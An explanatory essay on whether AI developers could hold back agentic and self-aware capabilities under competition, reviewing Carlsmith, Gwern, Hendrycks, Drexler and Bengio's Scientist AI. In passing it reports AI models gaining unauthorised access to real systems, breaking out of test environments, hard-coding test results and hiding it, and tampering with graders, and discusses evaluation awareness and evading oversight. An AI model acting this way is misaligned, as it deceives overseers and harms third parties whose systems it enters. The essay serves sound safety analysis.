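# Could AI developers decline to build agentic and self-aware capabilities under competitive pressure?

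## What developers would be giving up, and why it matters

AI companies build their most capable products from large models, which are neural networks that learn first from huge amounts of text and then from practice at particular tasks. A growing part of that practice is meant to teach models to carry out work as well as answer questions. Some researchers worry that this practice also equips models to mislead the people who supervise them or, in the worst case, to take power from them. These researchers ask whether a company could leave out the worrying abilities, or at least delay adding them.

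Competition makes these capabilities hard to give up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell rival models for writing software and doing research, and Meta develops its own. All four took part in the pilot exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies that build them. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also compete, often with models that anyone can download.

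### Agency and self-knowledge

Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent in the morning to move a company's billing records to a new database. The agent reads the existing code, writes a plan, edits several dozen files, runs the tests, works out why some fail, and returns a finished change in the evening. The engineer chose the goal and will check the result, but the agent made the decisions in between. Tool AI, by contrast, answers, predicts or advises and leaves every action to people. The same engineer could ask a model which files need changing, then edit them by hand. Agents were already doing significant engineering work inside AI companies by the time METR (2026) published its June progress report.

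Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how people train and test it, and what circumstances it is in. Calling a model "self-aware" in this sense doesn't imply that it is conscious. A chatbot shows a little situational awareness when it tells a user that it can't give last night's football score because its training data ended months ago. So does a model that receives emails from an invented company, notices the implausible names and dates, and writes in its working notes that this is probably a test. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness. Developers try to measure it because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it will behave in real use.

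Self-knowledge is also useful in practice, and a model without it can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and the systems were real. A model that better understood its circumstances might have stopped, but it might also have carried on despite knowing that the targets were real.

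Much of the recent gain in agentic capability comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result of a task and leaves it to find the steps. The developer sets a task whose result a program can check, such as repairing software until it passes its tests, and has the model attempt it many times. Suppose 12 of 100 attempts pass. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.12. A common form of the method then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and the choices in failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0 − 0.12 = −0.12. The developer repeats this over many tasks. Because the developer doesn't have to specify the steps, the method suits long tasks whose steps nobody could write down. For the same reason, developers have trouble controlling what the model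 learns. If the model passed three of the twelve times by altering the tests instead of repairing the software, training reinforces those three attempts as strongly as the other nine. Knowing how the grader works can also raise the score, so training for results may build situational awareness even if nobody intended it.

### Why the combination worries people

A good coding agent is not obviously a threat to anyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) proposed three properties to identify which systems would be a threat.

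Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. As a rough check, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use those answers in its planning.

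The argument needs all three properties. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans but represents nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may contain a great deal of information about power, yet on Carlsmith's definition it is not planning agentically unless it produces the plan to advance an objective of its own. A system with plans and awareness but weak abilities might try to gain power and fail. A system with all three properties is a problem because more power helps with almost any objective, and a capable planner that can represent this fact has a reason to seek power whatever its ultimate objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

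Customers pay for advanced capability, so a developer looking for something to leave out would naturally consider the other two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build those in as well, chiefly because they are so useful. Situational awareness is not quite the same as strategic awareness, since a model can notice a test without representing anything about power. But to plan around its off switch, a model must know that the switch exists and who controls it, so situational awareness supplies part of what strategic awareness needs. Developers might also consider leaving out some of the abilities under advanced capability, especially hacking and automated AI research. These are takeover-relevant capabilities, meaning they would help an AI system gain or keep power against human wishes.

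Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, called that estimate highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith also named unclear concepts related to "agency" as one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. Carlsmith's 2021 description of existing systems as lacking planning, strategic awareness, or both is now hard to apply to an agent that spends a day moving a database.

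### Why the order of arrival matters

A misaligned model is one that has picked up an objective its developer did not intend. The harm it causes depends on how well it can deceive its overseers and how much damage it could do if it got past them. If models start attempting deception while they are still weak, most attempts will be clumsy. When an overseer finds an altered log file or a false test report, the damage will be small and the developer will learn that this kind of training produces deception. A long period of such failed attempts would give developers safety evidence with about as little harm as they could hope for.

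If skill at deception and the power to do harm arrive together, that period may never happen. The first serious attempt to deceive would then come from a model that can avoid detection and do great damage. Until then, the developer would see the same clean record that an honest model would produce. There is some reason to expect the two to arrive together, because one training run can improve the abilities behind both. Planning far ahead, predicting what an observer will check and recognising a test all help with deception, and long-range planning is just as useful for hacking or running a research programme.

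On this argument, a developer that held back its models' situational awareness or hacking skill while improving their other capabilities would prolong the period in which their failures are visible and do little damage.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it depends heavily on someone looking for failures. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30, 2026. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were assembling material to share with METR. Because the search was incomplete, a failure by a current model went unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

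Developers who catch a failure may not learn the right thing from it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has just trained its models to game the alignment tests. If a developer trains a model against every deception it catches, the model might deceive less, or it might only become harder to catch.

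Developers also can't count on capabilities growing smoothly enough to schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than the company believes. If evaluation awareness is more prevalent, developers could misjudge the order in which abilities arrived even after the fact.

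### Five ways to hold back

"Holding back" covers several different things a developer might do, and they cost different amounts and protect against different dangers.

- Not training a capability. A developer could leave hacking tasks out of its reinforcement learning altogether, or decline to train on jobs that last longer than an hour. Some of the ability may turn up anyway as a by-product of other training.
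- Delaying a capability. OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in agentic coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By late September, Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.
- Building narrower or non-agentic systems. These would include tool AI and specialised models for jobs such as translation or classifying proteins. The catch is that people can assemble narrow parts into something broader. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one system that generates plans, another that predicts earnings, another that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another that hands out the sub-tasks. None of them need be pursuing the company's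 earnings, but the whole assembly is. It does at least leave places where a human could do one of the steps.
- Withholding self-knowledge from training, for example by removing text about AI models and how companies test them. Carlsmith thought the usual practice of training on large amounts of internet text poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its situation, and warned that a sophisticated system might infer what its developers had left out.
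- Building a capability and not releasing it, or releasing it to only a few users. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model is an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts it among decisions that were commercially costly and good for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several of them.

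The last item differs in kind from the rest. Training restraint means declining, delaying or altering training so that a model does not gain a capability. Release restraint means building the capability but delaying its release or limiting who may use it. A delay can be either kind, depending on whether the developer delays training or release. A company that finishes training on schedule but launches three months late has restrained only the release.

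For the dangers described above, declining to release a model is very different from declining to build it, though people often conflate the two. Withholding a hacking model keeps it away from criminals, which is valuable, but the model still exists. Somebody could steal it, and its developer can use it, including for research towards the next model. As of July 15, 2026, Anthropic's most capable model overall, by a slight margin, was one it called Model 2 and used only internally. In its own analysis, Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from outside customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. Keeping a model that deceives its overseers inside the company therefore does not remove the main risk. Non-release is also not good evidence of caution, since a company may have built the model for internal work.

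Training restraint leaves no such model to steal or misuse. But the developer also gives up the benefits of using it internally, as well as the sales, and outsiders will find the restraint harder to confirm. A developer that does this without assurance that others will match it is practising unilateral restraint. Many current proposals instead call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development, preferably with rivals under the same limits.

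### What keeps current models safe

This would matter less if developers already had good evidence that their models' objectives were sound. Anthropic argued in its August report that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its reasons included that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that remained possible.

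In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They described their own review as relatively lightweight, worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and accepted terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although they say they changed none of their conclusions.

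A judgment that models are safe because they lack certain capabilities holds only until they gain them, and Anthropic and its rivals are working to make models more capable. This is the strongest reason to take training restraint seriously now. It is not decisive, because better evidence about models' actual goals would also support a judgment that they are safe, if anyone could produce it.

METR has relied on models' limited capabilities before when judging risk. Reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) thought the model could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would not expose, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR reviewed the risk from automated research and development, where the extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors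 with little or no human direction. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research in key domains. By November, that argument was weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again rated the catastrophic risk as low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

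## The case that competition leaves no room to hold back

If models are safe mainly because they lack certain capabilities, the obvious precaution is to stop adding capabilities. Some writers think competition rules this out. They argue that a developer that declined to build agents would lose its customers to one that built them, and that its own models might become agentic anyway. The argument rests on economic premises about what buyers pay for and what happens to a company that doesn't sell it, and on technological premises about what training produces when a developer pushes hard for results. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow development, because a law can change what is profitable but not what a given kind of training does to a model.

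### Taking people out of the loop

The best-known version of the argument is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay since extended. Gwern was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that advanced AI could remain a tool. Karnofsky pointed out that most software works out which action would score best and then shows the answer to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action, but programmers can leave out that second step as long as they can separate it from the first.

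Gwern's first reply is that leaving out agency makes the work too slow. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the machine's work and one for a person to check the result. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If the machine then becomes ninety times as fast, the job takes 1.1 hours and the check takes up 91% of that, so a rival that drops the check finishes eleven times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody speeds up limit the gain from speeding up the others. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where if a human caused half the delay, speeding up everything else could at most double the system's speed. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as models improve, even if people remain just as good at checking.

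People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Gwern adds that people who supervise a reliable system lose the skill to correct it. Gwern also says that armed forces feel the same pressure as companies. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

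This economic argument is most convincing where customers value speed and success is easy to measure. A chess game has a clear result, but a software change can pass its tests and still contain a security hole, so reviewers can be useful even though they slow the work. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". That is weaker than the claim that competition leaves no room to hold back. Airliners, for example, still carry pilots, although Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer.

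As for demand, Gwern wrote that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". A driver, for example, wants to be at the destination, and directions are a poor substitute. This was largely a forecast in 2016, but by 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares could describe it as happening. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. They cite a January 2025 post in which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, along with similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google.

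Announcements show what companies hoped to sell, not necessarily what customers wanted. The companies' own use of agents is better evidence. METR found agents doing significant engineering work inside these companies, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, which Lo and Zhao (2026) cite in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. A developer that gave up agents would now lose their research and engineering work, even if it kept every customer.

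### Why an agent might also be more intelligent

Gwern's bolder, technological claim is that even a buyer who wants only answers should prefer an agent, because a system that can choose its own computation, data and experiments will give better answers. Gwern's proof is that an agent can always behave exactly like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent does at least as well as the best tool on every task, and better wherever acting helps.

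The supporting evidence comes from several levels of machine learning. While producing a single answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, an algorithm can choose how large a correction to make and which examples to learn from. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a system must find the temperature at which a material fails, between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of 100 tests. If it chooses them, it can test the middle of the range, rule out half, and repeat, which takes seven tests. In general, for a tolerated error ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

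At the next level, algorithms design the networks themselves. Finally, a system can act on its surroundings and learn from what happens. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern thinks passive learning also leaves dangerous gaps. Records of expert play contain few of the terrible positions that experts avoid, so a program trained only on those records can make nonsensical moves when it reaches one.

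The proof is sound, but it compares only ideal systems. Gwern assumes enough data for the agent to learn when not to act, and admits that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. The proof doesn't show that the best agent a company can afford will outperform the best tool it can afford.

A more serious difficulty is that "agency" covers too much here. A mechanism that decides which words in a sentence deserve attention makes choices in Gwern's sense, and the most tool-like chatbot contains one. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four characteristics that increase it:

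- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

An algorithm that selects its own training examples is goal-directed, but it barely interacts with the outside world and doesn't need to plan far ahead. Most of Gwern's examples are similar. A developer could use them all and still refuse to build a system that acts for days without supervision.

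The essay's point about learning from the results of action, by contrast, has held up well, because outcome-based reinforcement learning works this way. A company could train a model by having it act in practice environments and then sell only its answers. But the model would keep the skills it had practised, so the company would have restricted the model's release but not its training.

Gwern later questioned whether even Google Maps is still a tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps the ones that increase use, while drivers follow the directions, change the traffic and send back new data. The whole system can pursue an outcome by acting on the world even if no component is an agent. An older forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool asked for the best plan will often recommend its own conversion into an agent. One commenter objected that a tool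 told to answer and stop would stop. Another asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agentic when each small addition seemed a good idea at the time. Such gradual additions are the more realistic worry for a company that has a product to improve every few months.

### Three routes to a planning, self-aware system

Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion with more reservations: many tasks seem to need neither planning nor strategic awareness, specialised systems may need less of both, and the danger of systems with these properties might discourage people from buying or building them. Carlsmith still saw three ways such systems could come about.

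Carlsmith gave the most weight to the economic reason for building agentic and self-aware systems, which is that they are useful. Running an experiment or launching a product requires choosing actions by predicting their effects, often in situations too new for trial and error. A system that helps with business or military strategy has to understand who holds power and how they might use it. Carlsmith would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if systems without these properties could do the same jobs equally well.

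AI developers might be able to decline to build these capabilities. Carlsmith thought that claims that AI would need an ability because humans use it had a "quite poor" record. Self-driving cars, for example, managed with little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. It was also unclear in 2021 whether the programs that wrote code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned in any deep sense. Since then, developers have turned to agents for software jobs that last hours or days. This is evidence that planning helps with long tasks, but it doesn't show that other approaches would have failed.

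Available techniques can also push developers toward building agents, because training an agent may be the cheapest way to do a task that doesn't require one. Many valuable jobs come with little training data, so it can be more efficient to build one general learner with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each job. Carlsmith compares this to making furniture. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. A cheaper fire-resistant material would remove that incentive, just as a cheaper way to train non-agentic systems would remove this incentive to build agents.

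Planning and awareness could also arise as by-products of sophistication. A developer might train a model only to predict text, and the model might come to plan internally because planning improves its predictions. Separate modules might interact to form an agent nobody designed. Carlsmith notes that designers may be unable to tell whether internal planning has developed, and thinks it is more likely to develop the more useful it is, since training tends to produce whatever works.

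By-products are the hardest of the three to avoid for a developer willing to hold back. A company that turns down useful agents loses sales, and one that turns down the cheapest technique pays more for training, but both know what they are refusing. Nobody proposes a by-product, so a cautious executive has nothing to reject. The company would have to detect the ability, trace it to something in the training, and remove it without losing the performance that the training was for. If it couldn't do all of that, the only sure way to avoid the ability would be to stop making models more competent. Even a monopoly would have this problem.

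The evidence for this route is suggestive, but weaker than its supporters sometimes imply. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a 2020 model trained to predict text, could imitate agents, but a model can do this without having an objective of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven". They point to OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values and, according to users, hid the code that did so. The developers wanted initiative and had trained for it, but they hadn't asked for the cheating. These cases show that training for results can bring unwanted behaviour along with wanted agency, but they don't show agency appearing where nobody sought it.

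Situational awareness looks more likely to arise as a by-product of training. Few customers ask for it, but models can learn it from internet text and from practice on graded tasks.

### One agent or many parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, accepted that agency has benefits but still expected narrower systems to win economically. Drexler rejects an often unstated assumption in the competitive argument, that because some tasks need planning, buyers need a single system that combines planning with broad knowledge, lasting objectives and access to everything. A company could instead buy forecasts, designs and code from separate services, each with a limited job.

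Carlsmith accepts much of this, but a divided system like the automated chief executive still plans as a whole. Every human step left inside it also adds delay, so a company in a hurry has a reason to automate those steps too, although Drexler disputes how strong that pressure would be. Developers have so far tended to sell one general model for many jobs, which counts against Drexler's forecast. Even so, evidence that customers want long tasks done is not yet evidence that they want one agent with wide powers to do them.

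### What the market selects

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a developer's good intentions would matter little, because competition determines which systems spread. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, three conditions Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI development meets all three because systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones and copy their rivals, and the more successful designs gain users.

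Small advantages add up when AI agents are copied repeatedly. Suppose half of all agents follow the rule "never break the law" and half follow "don't get caught breaking the law". The second group has more options, so suppose it spreads 10% faster in each round of copying. Its share rises from 50% to 72% after ten rounds and to more than 99% after fifty. Hendrycks expects this kind of selection to favour deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. He calls the resulting systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Companies would withdraw human checks after months without an error. If some developers built unselfish systems, others would build less scrupulous ones and outcompete them.

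Hendrycks also argues from history. Deep Blue, the chess computer of 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became more capable and harder to understand, until language models acquired abilities their makers had not anticipated. This history shows that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance, but not that selection produces selfishness.

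The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute that last step in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many docile animals because people decide which dogs reproduce. In the example above, if fines and lost customers made the lawbreaking agents spread 10% more slowly, they would all but disappear by the same arithmetic. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in this sense, since humans choose which ones to develop and release. They note that flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by customers who cared about safety. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses and is harder to understand, and that systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision would be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

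*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains a stronger version of this reply, in which selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and even sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy but treats it as a warning sign, because a system can spread by seeming useful without being useful.

None of this helps a developer that wants to leave out agency or self-knowledge. Boudry and Friederich dispute that markets will favour selfish systems, but not that they will favour agents. They also report a wide expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build situationally aware systems, because these will be much more powerful. So a developer could select against selfishness and still have a capable system, but selecting against situational awareness would make the system less capable.

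Whether selection favours good behaviour may depend on how autonomous AI becomes. Lo and Zhao model families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure, so they can fail together. "Aligned" copies spend some of their resources helping people, and people may restore those copies first after a failure. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how having some aligned copies can help a family grow over the long run. In a normal period, each self-directed copy leaves two successors and each aligned copy leaves one. In one period out of ten, a shared fault wipes out every copy, and people restore only the aligned ones. A family with no aligned copies grows fastest until the first fault and then disappears. Long-run growth is fastest when the aligned share f is 20%, which maximises 0.9 log(2 − f) + 0.1 log f. But if more than about 18% of the self-directed copies can recover without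 human help, the best aligned share falls to zero.

In Lo and Zhao's full model, selection also favours some alignment only if people can tell which systems have helped them and the systems still need people's help to recover from failures. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to worry about the agentic capability that customers are paying for, since recovering from a failure without help is an agentic skill.

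Human control of copying is also a weaker safeguard than the comparison with dogs suggests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments, according to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). Lo and Zhao report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and that about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people had chosen which model to build and run, but developers, like dog breeders, can select only for what they observe.

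Hendrycks argues that only unprecedented global and economic coordination could suspend the competition on which selection depends. An agreement about which products to sell would relieve the economic pressure, but it would not stop abilities from emerging as by-products of training. Developers would have to agree on how they train to prevent that.

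## The case that useful AI does not need agency or self-knowledge

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a way to change AI training to prevent agency that could otherwise arise as a by-product. Others would keep models similar to today's but limit how much they may do on their own. Bengio and this second group hold that people can get cures, forecasts or working code without building an agent.

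AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a strong example of useful AI without agency. It takes a protein's chemical sequence and returns a predicted structure, along with an estimate of how reliable the prediction is. It doesn't order supplies or plan a research programme, yet biologists around the world use it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold answers only one kind of question. The proposals below are attempts to build similarly useful non-agentic AI for open-ended work, where nobody can specify the inputs and outputs in advance.

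### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames both stages of current training for unwanted goals. He explains that models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing their own goals. They then learn by trial and error to get results or to please human raters, who often prefer flattery to the truth.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) first described the alternative in detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they call it Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of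 loss of control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only possible action would be to report probabilities.

The original design has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that could explain the available data and weights each one by how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. Suppose theory A takes 10 bits and theory B takes 12. A then starts out four times as probable, but if the data are four times as likely under B, the two end up equally probable.

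An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose A and B are equally probable. If A implies that a drug never damages the liver and B implies a 40% chance that it does, the answer is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Ordinary training might produce a model that relies only on A and predicts no risk. No computer could list every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would have to approximate the average.

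The inference machine also carries nothing over from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues think a goal requires a lasting record of what the system is pursuing, and they describe Scientist AI as having no persistent goals or built-in situational awareness.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), specifies how to train the central network, now called the Predictor. One of its two main requirements is to label the training data by source. If a manufacturer writes that its product is safe, the dataset records only that the manufacturer wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code are recorded as facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) points out that if the internet filled up with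 pages declaring the Earth flat, the system would learn more about the people who write such pages but would not necessarily come to treat their claim as true.

The other requirement is consequence invariance, which means that an answer's effects on the world must not influence training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a Brazilian footballer who has to predict the result of a match he is playing in for Brazil. He could be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training that rewards a system for forecasts about events it can influence creates the same incentive. The Predictor would therefore learn only from a fixed set of data, and its developers could not choose between saved versions by how they performed after release. The requirement rules out outcome-based reinforcement learning, the source of much of the recent progress in agents.

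The Predictor is designed to work with a second network, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate claims, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The Explainer can propose inventive and even misleading claims, because a claim counts only if it passes this check.

Ordinary software, called the scaffold, controls what reaches the user. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of serious harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero supposes a 30% probability if it is released. If the probability were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing it would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7, and the user would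 get no prediction. The same check could work on another company's agent. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats the Predictor as a supervisor for other systems, gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

This check weakens the claim that useful AI can do without self-knowledge. To forecast what will happen if it releases an answer, the Predictor has to represent itself as a system whose answers people read and act on, which is a kind of situational awareness. As protection, the 2026 design gives the system no motive to exploit this knowledge, rather than depriving it of the knowledge.

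### What the safety proof covers

The 2026 paper also includes a theorem that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

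Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many false assurances of safety, all consistent with one another, which a random network would hardly ever produce, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. A sceptic who thinks that goals tend to develop in any sufficiently capable system would dispute that C is small, and the theorem can't settle that. Bengio and colleagues also allow that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, although a dangerous one would still have to coordinate its errors. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, hostile prompts, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor.

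### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to LawZero (2026), Nvidia gave it computing resources in July 2026 to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components, and Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million two months later.

Scientist AI is so far more theory than product. The rest of the design depends on the source-labelling step, but the 2026 paper lists what that step must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring account from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guard for other systems. Until then, nobody can compare Scientist AI with the agents that companies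 already sell.

LawZero has published one experimental result that bears on self-knowledge, though in ordinary language models. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by blanking out some of it or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from a few examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

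Developers have used the first kind of interference, dropout, during training. The researchers therefore discuss whether a model might learn to tell from its own internal activity that it is being trained. If so, a developer that removed every document about AI from its training data could still end up with a model with some situational awareness. The experiment shows only that models can detect the interference when asked, not that any of them uses this ability to recognize training.

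Bengio and colleagues also require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, so LawZero would have to keep up with much larger companies. Their short-term plan avoids this by adapting an existing frontier model to suggest what might go wrong with a request. This is much easier, but the guard would inherit the training that Bengio blames for the problem. Training a guard from scratch offers stronger guarantees but will take longer.

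### Searching for a drug without an agent

Suppose a laboratory has a compound that reduces scarring in the lungs of mice and wants to know how it works. The Explainer suggests two mechanisms: the compound blocks protein A, or it blocks protein B. The Predictor finds them equally likely. The scientists have two experiments in mind and ask the Predictor what each would show:

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if A is right | Chance of a positive result if B is right |
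|---|---|---|
| Try the compound on cells that lack protein A | 10% | 90% |
| Give the mice a higher dose | 80% | 70% |

A short program can use these numbers to recommend an experiment. The first experiment should yield about 0.53 bits of information about the mechanism, out of a possible 1, and the second about 0.01, so the program recommends the first, the cell experiment. If the compound still works on those cells, the probability of mechanism B rises from 50% to 90%, and the scientists can include that result when they ask their next question. Bengio and colleagues have this kind of procedure in mind when they say that probabilistic predictions can guide experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent.

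People still have to order the cells, run the experiment, notice if a sample is contaminated and enter the result. They must also decide whether a predicted 20% risk of liver damage is acceptable for a disease this serious, because the Predictor has no preference. Later, regulators must approve the trial and doctors must recruit patients.

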